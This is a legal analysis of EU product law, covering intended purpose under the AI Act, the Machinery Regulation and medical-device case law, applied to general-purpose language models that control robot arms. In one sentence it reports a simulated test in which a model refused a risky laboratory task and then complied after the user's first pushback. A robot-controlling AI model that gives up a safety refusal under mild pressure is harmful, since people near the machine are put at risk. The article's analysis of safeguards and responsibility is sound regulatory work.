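# Who is responsible when a general-purpose AI model controls a machine: intended purpose in EU product law

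## How product law uses a declared purpose, and how a language model comes to move a machine

Product-safety law in the European Union ties a manufacturer's duties to the use it declares for its product, usually called the intended purpose. The manufacturer of a drill, for example, states what the drill is for in the manual, the advertising and the technical file, and inspectors judge the drill's safety largely against that use. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, took this concept from product law. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers most robots, also uses it.

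A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single use of this kind. It writes letters and code, and in 2026 several research groups had such models operate robot arms without extra training for the robot. If such an arm injures someone, the company behind the model, the maker of the arm, whoever connected the two and the person who gave the order may each blame the others. Who is responsible depends heavily on who declared what purpose, and sometimes nobody declared one.

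### From a declared use to the CE mark

Suppose a company makes robot arms for packing lines. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), it starts by setting the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It lists the hazards that arise within those limits, such as a crushed hand or a dropped load, and estimates how bad each injury could be and how likely it is. It must then design out the hazards it can, add guards or other protective measures against the rest, and tell users about any risk that remains, in that order.

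The manufacturer then compiles a technical file and carries out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the machine meets the regulation's health and safety requirements. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone, but for some listed categories it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved for such checks. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine complies. The manufacturer keeps the file for at least ten years. If it later has reason to believe that the machine does not comply, it must correct the fault, withdraw the machine from sale or recall it. Where people are at risk, it must also inform the authorities immediately.

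All of this depends on the first step. A fence can make an arm safe at a packing station, but it doesn't protect people who take plates from an arm in a canteen. A manufacturer who considered only packing will not have assessed the risks in the canteen.

Manufacturers must account for foreseeable misuse, so they cannot avoid responsibility just by writing a narrow manual. The Machinery Regulation defines such misuse as a use contrary to the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), tells manufacturers to put themselves in the place of the average user. It adds that a tool meant for professionals may end up with amateurs, and that the design and instructions must allow for this. But in another of the guide's examples, a firm that makes machine tools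 for trained, supervised workers is not responsible when someone else rents them out to untrained consumers. The guide is not legally binding, though ICAEW (2022), a professional body for accountants, calls it key to interpreting the rules. The boundary of foreseeable misuse is therefore unclear even for ordinary machines.

### The same idea in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use, and the evidence for it is what the provider wrote in the instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The Machinery Regulation's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse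 mentions only human behaviour.

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. For example, a warehouse that runs a sorting robot is a deployer, but a parent who runs the same robot at home is not.

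Placing on the market and putting into service are the two events that start the duties. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system or model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, each unit of a physical product counts separately, so a robot that leaves the factory after a rule changes must meet the new rule even if its design is old. Putting into service is the supply of an AI system for first use, directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use, "for its intended purpose". This definition presupposes that somebody has given the system a purpose, even if the provider built it for its own use.

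What does the purpose decide? Above all, whether a system counts as high-risk, the class that carries most of the Act's duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. One route into the class is a list of sensitive uses, for instance selecting job applicants. The other, in Article 6(1), concerns products, and it has two conditions, both of which a system must meet. In the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, they are roughly these:

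- the AI system is itself a product under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product;
- those product laws require a third-party conformity assessment, for health and safety reasons, before the product goes on sale or into service.

Software that keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open would meet both conditions, because lifts need outside assessment, but software that picks the music in the lift would fail the first condition. The duties under this route apply from 2 August 2028. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) complained in *Embodied AI* that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped confusingly for robots. The amendment of July 2026 has since rewritten the definition of a safety component and moved machines out of most of the Act.

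The European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act explain that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An AI agent, meaning software that takes in information and acts on it, for example by calling functions in other programs, will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. Article 3 defines intended purpose only for AI systems. General-purpose models have separate rules and, under the Act's definitions, no intended purpose. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and others can build it into many different systems.

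### From camera image to moving arm

A language model outputs text, which can't turn a motor by itself, so a program runs in a loop between the model and the hardware. Most of the systems that researchers described in 2026 work roughly as follows.

1. Cameras photograph the workspace. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a test of leading models on robot-arm tasks, there are two small images, one from a fixed camera and one from the arm's wrist. The program adds the state of the robot as text, including how far the gripper's fingers have actually closed.
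2. The program sends all this to the model, along with a person's instruction and a standing text that describes the robot and lists the available commands.
3. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one command and fills in its values, such as a target position for the gripper. Some calls move nothing. In *SOLVE* (2026), for example, one tool converts points in a camera image into positions in the room.
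4. Ordinary software checks the call and converts it into joint movements. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a target that fails the check produces an error message and no motion, and the model tries again. The software in *From Reasoning to Action* cuts back any movement that is too fast or out of bounds.
5. A controller drives the actuators, the motors in the joints and the gripper, and the arm moves.
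6. The cameras take new pictures, the program returns them with the result of the last call, and the loop starts over. It ends when the model outputs a command for "done" or "give up", or when a limit runs out, which in *From Reasoning to Action* is 80 calls to the model.

The model in this loop can be one that anyone can rent over the internet. The code and text around it tie it to a particular machine. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) connects one unchanged model to different robots through adapters, small programs that translate its requests into each robot's own commands. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses a settings file for each workstation to store the camera positions, joint limits and hardware addresses. Whoever writes such files determines much of how the machine can move, and that is usually not the company that trained the model.

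Designs differ in how much of the movement the model determines. At one end of the range, it only plans. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test, the model plans for an arm in a simulated university laboratory, using ready-made routines called pick, place and pour. The model specifies the flask and the beaker, and fixed code controls the grasp and the tilt. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) has the model write short Python programs that call similar routines from a library the researchers wrote.

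Vision-language-action models are at the other end. Their developers train them on robot data to output movements directly. Perlo and colleagues describe the method as treating control like next-word prediction, with the network continuing a sequence of images and text with a motor command. GPT-6 Astra in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* is between the two. It chose the gripper's target positions itself, without ready-made pick or place routines, but nobody had trained it on robot movements for that purpose. Some systems mix the approaches. The agent in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) has five tools, including a planned routine for picking things up and a trained movement model for jobs that the routines do not cover.

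The difference matters for responsibility. An engineer can read a pour routine, test it repeatedly and write down what it does. If a trained network generates the movement instead, the engineer can still test it but can hardly read how the network produces it. However, a company that trains a model specifically to move robots can hardly deny that it intended this use, whereas the supplier of a general language model may never have mentioned robots.

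### Model supplier, hardware maker, integrator, owner

Four parties are involved when such a machine causes harm. The model supplier makes the general-purpose model available, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. Under the AI Act, it is the provider of the model, and its duties mostly concern documentation and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. The hardware maker builds the arm or the vehicle. The integrator combines the model, control software and hardware into one working machine, and writes the standing text, the adapter and the speed limits. The owner has the machine and tells it what to do.

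These roles describe what people do, and they don't correspond one to one with the legal titles. An integrator who sells the finished robot under its own name is normally both its manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation and the provider of the AI system inside it. A factory that wires up an arm for its own production line is both integrator and owner, and the Machinery Regulation treats anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use as a manufacturer. The hardware maker may have sold a complete machine or only partly completed machinery, which is an assembly that cannot yet perform any specific application. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, someone who changes the purpose of another company's AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

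### One arm, two uses

Suppose a language model controls a robot arm through a program with the commands pick and place. On Monday the owner types "sort these parcels by postcode". On Tuesday someone in the same building types "give the girl the knife". The program runs the same code both times; only the object and the destination differ. The model supplier's documents describe a model for a wide range of tasks. The arm's manual gives its reach, speed and maximum load, and the program's notes explain how to call pick. Only the users' instructions, typed a few seconds before the arm moved, mention parcels or a knife.

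If a product's manual doesn't state its intended use, the Blue Guide's fallback is to infer it from the ordinary use that the product's design and construction suggest. That works for a bread slicer, but the design of a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper suggests only that it picks things up.

If the integrator did declare a use, such as parcel sorting, then using the arm to hand someone a knife is misuse, and the question is whether that misuse was foreseeable. It arguably was, since the machine accepts plain language and people will type whatever occurs to them, but that reasoning makes almost everything foreseeable and would require the integrator to assess the risks of every task an arm can do. The Blue Guide gives the integrator some defence, because it says that a manufacturer need not expect users to ignore the lawful conditions of use.

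Lawyers have had the same argument about chatbots. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Luca Bertuzzi's report for the news service MLex, which appeared in CEE Legal Matters, gives both sides. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance distinguished between intending a use and merely not preventing it. On this view, if the provider of a general-purpose system never mentions a risky use, it has not intended that use, and most of the responsibility shifts to the user. The opposite view is that a regulator could treat a use that the provider's own policy allows as part of the system's purpose.

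The European Commission has since leaned towards the stricter reading. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes it. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form. They also resolve less about the arm's status than about a chatbot's, because handing someone a knife is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. However broadly the arm's purpose is read, its high-risk status still depends on the two conditions of Article 6(1).

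Under the Machinery Regulation, a control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It is unclear whether this wording covers a model with fixed weights. If it does, the movement space is easier to enforce than the task. Software can enforce joint limits, but a machine may move a knife along the same path as a parcel. An integrator also cannot rely on the model to refuse. In one simulated episode of *SayDo*, the model declined a job involving a flask, then gave way the first time the user pushed back.

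An integrator could restrict the objects instead. The picking routine in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* accepts only names from a list that an object detector supplies, and it would be simple to remove every name except "parcel". The arm would then have a defined task that could be stated in a manual and checked by an inspector, but it would lose most of what a general-purpose model adds.

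## A brain-wave recorder sold without a medical purpose, and who decides what a product is for

An integrator who limits a robot arm to handling parcels, and writes that limit into the manual, relies on the law to accept a manufacturer's own statement of what its product is for. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled on how much weight that statement carries in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a dispute between two makers of brain-wave recorders. The case concerned medical devices, but it matters for AI because the directive on medical devices defined intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising, and the AI Act's definition has almost the same structure.

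### The recorder

BioSemi, a Dutch company, made ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi intended it for cognitive science research on healthy volunteers. Its website described the system as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease", according to the law firm Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012). BioSemi therefore sold it without the CE mark that medical devices must carry.

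Brain Products sold a similar recorder for clinical use, with the CE mark. It sued BioSemi in Hamburg under German competition law, arguing that ActiveTwo also needed the mark because it could be used in diagnosis, regardless of what the website said. BioSemi replied that the manufacturer's intended purpose decides whether a product needs the mark, even if a buyer could rebuild the system into a diagnostic device. The Dutch health authority also saw no need for certification. Two Hamburg courts dismissed the claim, and Brain Products appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

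The wording of the directive gave Brain Products a decent case. The directive listed four groups of purposes that make something a medical device. The first two concern disease, injury and handicap, and the fourth is contraception. The third includes the investigation "of the anatomy or of a physiological process" and doesn't mention illness. Recording brain waves plainly fits that description. BioSemi could win only if the third group contained an unwritten condition that the purpose must be medical.

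In *Messgerät* (2011), the order that sent this question to the Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof doubted that a product in the third group needs a medical purpose to be a medical device. Breast implants fall under that group even when the buyer only wants to look different, and a contraceptive diaphragm is a medical device though it treats no disease. The judges' more basic objection was that a manufacturer that chooses a use covered by the definition should not be able to escape it by adding that the use isn't medical. The directive was meant to give patients, users and third parties a high level of protection, and the judges thought manufacturers should not be able to take that protection away.

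The Court of Justice disagreed, holding on 22 November 2012 that an object made for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if it is meant for a medical purpose. Covington gives the main reasons. The directive's title refers to medical devices and its provisions repeatedly refer to patients, whereas BioSemi's test subjects were healthy volunteers. Under a 2007 amendment, general-purpose software does not become a medical device when a hospital uses it. The directive was also meant to help trade in medical devices by removing differences between national rules, and the Court saw no reason to extend it to other goods.

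Paolo Mengozzi, the Advocate General (a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide), had proposed a limit on the manufacturer's power to decide what a product is for. A product that by its nature can only be meant for medical use would count as a medical device even if the manufacturer described it as something else. For example, a pacemaker labelled as an ornament would presumably still count as a medical device. The Court did not take up his proposal.

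When the case returned to Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof partly filled this gap in *Messgerät II* (2013). It ruled for BioSemi but held that a manufacturer can exclude medical use only if it does so clearly enough and does not act arbitrarily. The court judged clarity from the point of view of the buyers, who were scientists familiar with electrophysiology and would understand the restriction. It found that the restriction was not arbitrary because nothing suggested that it was scientifically untenable or contradictory. ActiveTwo was also unsuitable for diagnosis as sold, since a buyer would have had to install a conversion program and then add diagnostic software from other companies.

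The German judges treated the missing software as evidence that BioSemi's declared purpose was honest. They did not say that missing software would be enough without the declaration. A language model likewise cannot move a robot arm as supplied, but a model supplier who has declared nothing about robots is in a weaker position than BioSemi was.

### Prescription software and blank wristbands

The Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to software in *Snitem*, its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*. The legal scholars Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe it as the Court's first decision on stand-alone software as a medical device. This time the industry wanted its products classed as medical devices. France had made certification compulsory for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Philips France and the trade association Snitem argued that some of this software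 already carried the CE mark as a medical device, so France could not demand a second certificate.

The Court agreed that some of the software was a medical device. Software has a medical purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of interactions or excessive doses, but not if it only stores or transmits records or names the generic version of a drug. Software that gives dose warnings qualifies even though it affects the patient's body only through the doctor, because the test is the software's purpose and not how it produces its effect.

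Two parts of the judgment bear on general-purpose AI. First, use in a medical setting is not enough to make software a medical device, because the purpose that the manufacturer defines must be "specifically medical". Second, the Court judged software function by function. If one module checks doses and another files letters, only the first needs the CE mark, and under the Commission guidance that the Court cited, the manufacturer must identify the boundary between them. That boundary is hard to identify inside a language model, because the same network checks the dose and drafts the letter. The manufacturer could instead set the boundary in the surrounding program, for example by offering a letter-writing screen and no way to enter a prescription.

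In July 2026 the Court returned to the subject in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank plastic wristbands for identifying patients. The maker's advertising cited statistics on medical errors and said that the bands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German fair-trading association sued a distributor for selling them without checking for a CE mark. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that the Court set a two-part test. The manufacturer's statements about use must point to a medical purpose, and the product must be objectively capable of a medical function. The wristbands failed both parts, because the error statistics were sales talk that did not describe what a wristband does, and a name badge would have identified the patient equally well.

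The law firm Heuking, in *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026), says the second part keeps harmless products out of the medical rules and also stops manufacturers from evading those rules by leaving medical language off the label. The first effect is clear from the judgment, but the second doesn't seem to follow. If a product must meet both parts, a lack of capability can exclude it, but capability cannot bring in a product whose maker has declared no medical use. The wristband case tested only exclusion, which is the easier question. For a highly capable product whose label mentions no medical use, the best authorities are still Mengozzi's remark and the German rule against arbitrary exclusions.

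The wristbands resemble a general-purpose model in that the buyer finishes the product. Another law firm's note, Sidley's *Is my product a medical device*, points out that the possibility of later printing did not change how the Court classified the bands at the point of supply. Sidley draws only limited lessons from this, since the Court did not explain what printing could have made a band medical. Still, the ruling gives a model supplier some support for arguing that a customer's later additions are the customer's responsibility.

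### Where the Commission's draft departs from the courts

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, by contrast, treat the provider of a broad system as intending high-risk uses if it says nothing about them, and they disregard an exclusion if the provider's advertising contradicts it. Paragraph 12 applies this particularly where the system can perform such uses and people can be expected to try them. The relevant documents include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, manuals and advertisements. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of them.

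The rule on bare exclusions fits the case law well. BioSemi won because its label, manual and advertising were consistent about the product's purpose. A provider contradicts itself if its terms forbid screening job applicants but its sales page shows a recruiter doing this. The Bundesgerichtshof would probably have called such an exclusion arbitrary, or at least unclear.

The rule on silence is harder to reconcile with the judgments. In *Snitem*, general software stayed outside the medical rules unless the manufacturer specifically intended a medical use. The Commission's draft reverses this by placing a general system inside the high-risk rules unless its provider has excluded the high-risk uses. The draft also treats foreseeability strangely. Paragraph 10 correctly places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later foreseeable use helps to widen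 that purpose.

The Commission has a reasonable defence, though. BioSemi named one use, research, and kept to it, whereas a company that advertises an assistant for any task in any office makes a statement about use that, taken literally, covers ranking job applicants. The AI Act's definition is also wider than the one the Court applied in 2012, because it includes the technical documentation. If a provider's technical file contained test results on how well its system sorts CVs, the provider would find it hard to claim that it had never thought of recruitment. However, *Diagramm Halbach* discounts promotional material that doesn't describe actual use, and a court could treat "helps with everything" as material of that kind.

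The conflict is also narrower than it looks, because medical-device law still determines whether software is a medical device under the product-law route of Article 6(1), and the Commission's AI guidelines cannot change the answer. If a doctor pastes a patient's drug list into a general chatbot and it warns of an interaction, the chatbot has done roughly what the software in *Snitem* did. But it is probably not a medical device unless its maker specifically intended that use, however broadly the Commission reads the chatbot's purpose. The presumption in paragraph 12 therefore matters mainly for the list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment.

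The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, it then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have adopted one by early December. The guidelines will not bind the courts, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it should record its reasons.

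### How a customer becomes the provider

The reading of a system's purpose also determines who carries the duties, because of Article 25 of the AI Act. This article makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
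- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third situation matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose a company sells a chatbot as an office assistant for any task, and a recruitment agency sets it up to rank applicants. If the company's silence about recruitment means the chatbot was not intended for it, the agency has changed the purpose and becomes the provider, with all the paperwork that a builder of such systems must do. If the Commission's draft is right, the chatbot was high-risk from the day it went on sale, so its maker was the provider all along and the agency is an ordinary deployer. The outcome is less clear if the maker wrongly classified the chatbot as not high-risk, because the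 article refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". Read literally, those words would let the maker's mistake shift the provider's duties to the agency.

An agency that rents a bare model and builds its own ranking tool is a provider under the ordinary definition, without needing Article 25, because it has developed an AI system and put it into service under its own name.

When a customer does take over under Article 25, the first provider ceases to be the provider of that particular system but must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), spells out what this help includes where it is relevant:

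- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including access for testing and validation.

If the first provider clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to cooperate with the new provider or give it documents. This seems fair to a company whose customer has ignored an explicit ban. But the customer then takes on all the duties of a provider without the information needed to fulfil them, and the ban does not make the people the customer assesses any safer.

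The opt-out is also awkwardly drafted. It excludes "this paragraph", which includes the rule that releases the first provider from its role. Read literally, this means a company that forbade high-risk use would remain a provider of the altered system, while a company that forbade nothing would be released. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the legislators almost certainly meant to remove only those duties.

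Paragraph 4 of the article covers suppliers of parts, including AI models. The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph has no opt-out for suppliers who forbid high-risk use. It exempts those who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A company that posts a model for anyone to download may therefore have to sign written agreements with customers it doesn't know, and it is unclear how it would do so.

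These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. They mostly don't apply to robots, because the July 2026 amendment left only a handful of the AI Act's articles applicable to AI in machinery. The Commission wrote in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on all three situations. Until it publishes them, companies have little to rely on beyond the article's text.

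### Declared purpose or capability

The objection that the German judges raised in 2011 still has some force. If the maker's declaration decides, the party who knows most about a product, and who would have to pay for certification, also chooses whether the strict rules apply. The danger was small with BioSemi, because it had a real market of researchers and turning its recorder into a diagnostic device took extra software and some skill. But a general chatbot can already rank applicants or comment on a prescription, and its maker loses nothing by leaving those uses out of the brochure. This is an argument for judging general-purpose systems by their capabilities and foreseeable uses.

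But capability alone would be a poor test of whether a system is high-risk. A good general-purpose model can attempt nearly everything on the list of sensitive uses, so every system built on one would qualify, and the category would no longer separate dangerous products from harmless ones. The maker would also have to assess risks without knowing the setting. Ranking applicants for a warehouse in Poland raises different problems from ranking them for a French university, and only the customer knows which the tool will be used for. Dessislava Savova's distinction between intending a use and failing to prevent it rests on a similar intuition, that whoever decides to use a system in a particular way should be responsible for that use.

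Judging products by what their makers declare lets some dangerous ones through because the makers kept quiet, while judging them by capability burdens many makers whose customers only want their emails summarised. The dispute is partly about which of these mistakes is worse. The draft guidelines try to reduce the first by making silence count against the maker. But a maker can still avoid the rules by consistently excluding a use in its documents, even if the system remains able to do it.

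A third answer is already law, for a very different problem. Since December 2026, the Digital Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Almost any capable image generator could produce such images without safeguards, so a ban based on capability would have covered ordinary products, while one based on declared purpose would have caught only the crudest "nudify" apps. Article 5(1a) therefore bans a provider from supplying a system in two cases.

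The first is the familiar one, where producing the material is the system's intended purpose. The second has two conditions, and a system must meet both of them to fall under the ban:

- its design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

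Under the second case, a provider cannot rely on its terms of service, but it can still sell a powerful image generator if it has proper safeguards. Examples in the regulation's introductory recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and detecting abuse. Detecting abuse is how OpenAI came to cut off a hobbyist's rifle turret. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them. If users get round them, the provider must make reasonable corrections. What is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

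The test for users is simpler. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who uses a badly protected generator to make holiday posters does not break it, even if the generator once produces an illegal picture by accident.

A similar rule for models that move machines would require deciding whether dangerous movement is a foreseeable outcome and whether the supplier has taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The rule is difficult to transfer because a filter can often recognise a forbidden picture from the picture alone, whereas whether a command to move a gripper forty centimetres to the left is dangerous depends on who is standing there. The model supplier also usually cannot see who is there, although the integrator can.

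The other difficulty is the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". ActiveTwo needed a conversion program and other companies' software before it could be used for diagnosis, which sounds significant. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, GPT-6 Astra needed no robot training to control an arm, but it did need the arm itself, cameras, and a program to check its commands. If adding those counts as significant modification, a test like Article 5(1a) would apply to the integrator and not to the model supplier. If connecting a model to an arm comes to require only downloading a ready-made adapter, the same test could apply to the supplier even though nobody had changed the model.

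## A factory connects a language model to an industrial robot arm

Under machinery law, whoever turns the parts into a working machine has most of the duties, and connecting a language model to an arm is usually part of that work. In a hypothetical case, a factory that makes water pumps buys an industrial arm in spring 2027 and hires an integrator to build a packing cell, which consists of the arm, its gripper, sensors, fence and control software. The arm packs pump parts of up to 5 kg into boxes. One side of the fence stays open so that workers can bring bins of parts, and a laser scanner monitors the floor there. A general-purpose model, which the integrator rents over the internet, receives camera images and returns target positions for the gripper. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so the whole cell must comply with it.

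### The bare arm

The arm arrives with motors, a controller and a manual, but no gripper and no program. It counts as machinery only if it has a "specific application", which a recital of the regulation explains as the well-defined operations for which its maker designed it. An arm that can weld, paint or pack, depending on the tool the buyer attaches, has no specific application. If its maker also intends it only to be built into something larger, it is partly completed machinery. Robot makers commonly sell industrial arms this way. If the maker instead sold the arm with a gripper as a box-packing machine, the product would be complete machinery, even if the buyer still had to upload the packing program.

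The maker of partly completed machinery has fewer duties than a full manufacturer. It must meet the safety requirements relevant to the arm by itself, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of incorporation and supply assembly instructions. It does not put a CE mark on the arm under this regulation. The company that builds the cell must meet the requirements that nobody can fulfil before installation, such as the position of the fence. The arm's maker may never learn about the language model, because these duties do not require it to find out what will control the arm.

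### Who manufactures the finished cell

The arm, gripper and control software become machinery once they work together to pack pump parts, because they then have an application. The integrator is the manufacturer because it built the cell and sells it under its own name. It must assess the risks of the whole cell, including those from movements the model might produce, and sign the declaration of conformity.

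A different contract could change this. If the integrator only lends the factory a programmer by the hour, and the factory's own engineers choose the gripper, lay out the fence and decide how everything fits together, the factory has arguably made the machine for its own use and is therefore its manufacturer. The line between the two arrangements is vague. For companies that market machines, the definition of manufacturer includes those that have someone else design or build them. The part about machines for one's own use doesn't mention having someone else do this work, so a factory that orders a complete cell probably doesn't become its manufacturer merely by ordering it. *Transformation of machinery* (van der Heijden and van Leeuwen, 2024), a guideline from the Dutch industry federation FME, advises the parties to write into the contract who is responsible for the overall machine.

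The regulation places no obligations on the model supplier. It covers separately sold software only if the seller designs or intends it to perform a safety function. A general-purpose model does not fit that description, whatever the integrator later does with it.

According to a recital, conformity assessment is the manufacturer's job alone because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. The integrator knows its gripper and fence well, but it knows the model mainly from its own tests and the supplier's documents. National authorities can demand source code or programming logic from the technical file if they need it to check compliance. The integrator can hand over the program that connects the model to the arm, but the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are on another company's server. The weights also don't meet the regulation's definition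 of source code as text in a programming language that humans can understand.

University groups that connect language models to robot arms mostly avoid these problems, because the regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The exclusion does not cover a packing cell in a pump factory, even if the same software previously ran in a laboratory.

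### The factory adds the model later

Now suppose the integrator delivers the cell with an ordinary fixed program. The arm takes one type of pump housing from one spot and puts it in a box, following the same path every time. A year later, a factory engineer replaces the program with a language model so that the arm can pack mixed orders. This change may make the factory the manufacturer of the cell, even though it bought the cell with another company's CE mark on it.

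This happens if the change is a substantial modification. The definition in Article 3(16) has four elements, and a change must meet all of them:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine therefore needs either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

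Replacing the program clearly meets the first element. The second depends on what the integrator planned for, and the best evidence of that is the manual and the technical file. Van der Heijden and Van Leeuwen give the example of a warehouse sorter that its maker designed for 2.5 metres per second but set to 1.5. Raising the speed later is not a substantial modification, because the maker foresaw it and designed the safeguards for it. An integrator could likewise design its cell for any planning software that stays within stated limits. It would then remain the manufacturer when the customer connected a model, so a cautious integrator has a reason not to say in the manual that the cell is designed for such software.

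Staying silent doesn't completely free the integrator, which must still design for reasonably foreseeable misuse. By 2027, it is easy to predict that some customers will connect a language model to their robots. A change can be foreseeable even if the manufacturer did not foresee it. The integrator could therefore have failed in its own duty even though the factory also takes on new duties.

The third element requires comparing the cell before and after the model is connected. With the fixed program, the integrator could watch every movement the arm would make. With the model, the path varies from one part to the next, and the arm might pick up a screwdriver that someone left in a bin. How much risk this adds depends on what the original safeguards were designed to handle. The table compares a cell whose safeguards cover anything the arm can physically do with one whose integrator built the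 fence close to the programmed path to save floor space.

| Element | Safeguards cover the arm's full reach, speed and load | Fence follows the old program's path |
|---|---|---|
| Change after first use | Yes | Yes |
| Not foreseen or planned | Yes, if the integrator planned only for fixed programs | Yes |
| New hazard or greater risk | Unlikely for contact with the arm, possible for dropped or thrown parts | Yes, the arm can now reach people outside |
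| Protective measures of the listed kind | Probably none | Yes, if the cell needs a new scanner wired into the safety controls; doubtful if a fixed fence further out is enough |
| Factory becomes manufacturer | Probably not | Yes with the scanner, doubtful with the fence |

The last element is narrow. A plain mesh panel is a guard, but it sends no signal, so a factory can add one without altering the safety control system. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes a change that creates a serious danger if a mesh panel is enough to remove it. But the test is what the machine requires, so a factory cannot avoid the definition by leaving out a scanner that the cell needs.

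The Dutch guideline is stricter. Under its flowchart, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, regardless of the kind of protective measure needed. In one example, a company adapts a pallet-wrapping machine to take 60 kg rolls of foil instead of 20 kg rolls, and the guideline classes the change as substantial because of the strain of lifting the rolls. A hoist would solve that problem without changing the safety controls or affecting the machine's stability, so the example doesn't seem to fit Article 3(16). A factory that follows the flowchart may do more paperwork than the law requires, but that is safer than doing too little.

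The Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification does not mention purpose. If a factory turns a cell that packs one pump housing into a cell that handles any object on a table, that change alone does not make the factory the manufacturer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, by contrast, a company can become the provider by changing what a system is for. Under the Blue Guide's looser test, important changes to a product's original performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen think the guide's status under the new regulation is unclear but recommend following it when in doubt.

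### What follows for the factory

If the modification is substantial, Article 18 treats the factory as a manufacturer. The factory must then carry out a new conformity assessment against current requirements and declare conformity on its sole responsibility. A non-professional who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt from these obligations. Member States set the penalties for infringements, which may include criminal penalties in serious cases.

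The duties cover only what the change affects. If the cell is part of a longer production line and the factory's risk assessment shows that the model affects only the cell, the factory does not have to recertify the line. In a similar example in the guideline, a robot replaces a worker in the middle of a 15-year-old line. The robot station is new machinery and needs its own declaration. The neighbouring conveyors and access routes also need a new assessment because people could now be crushed where old and new equipment meet, but the rest of the line stays as it was.

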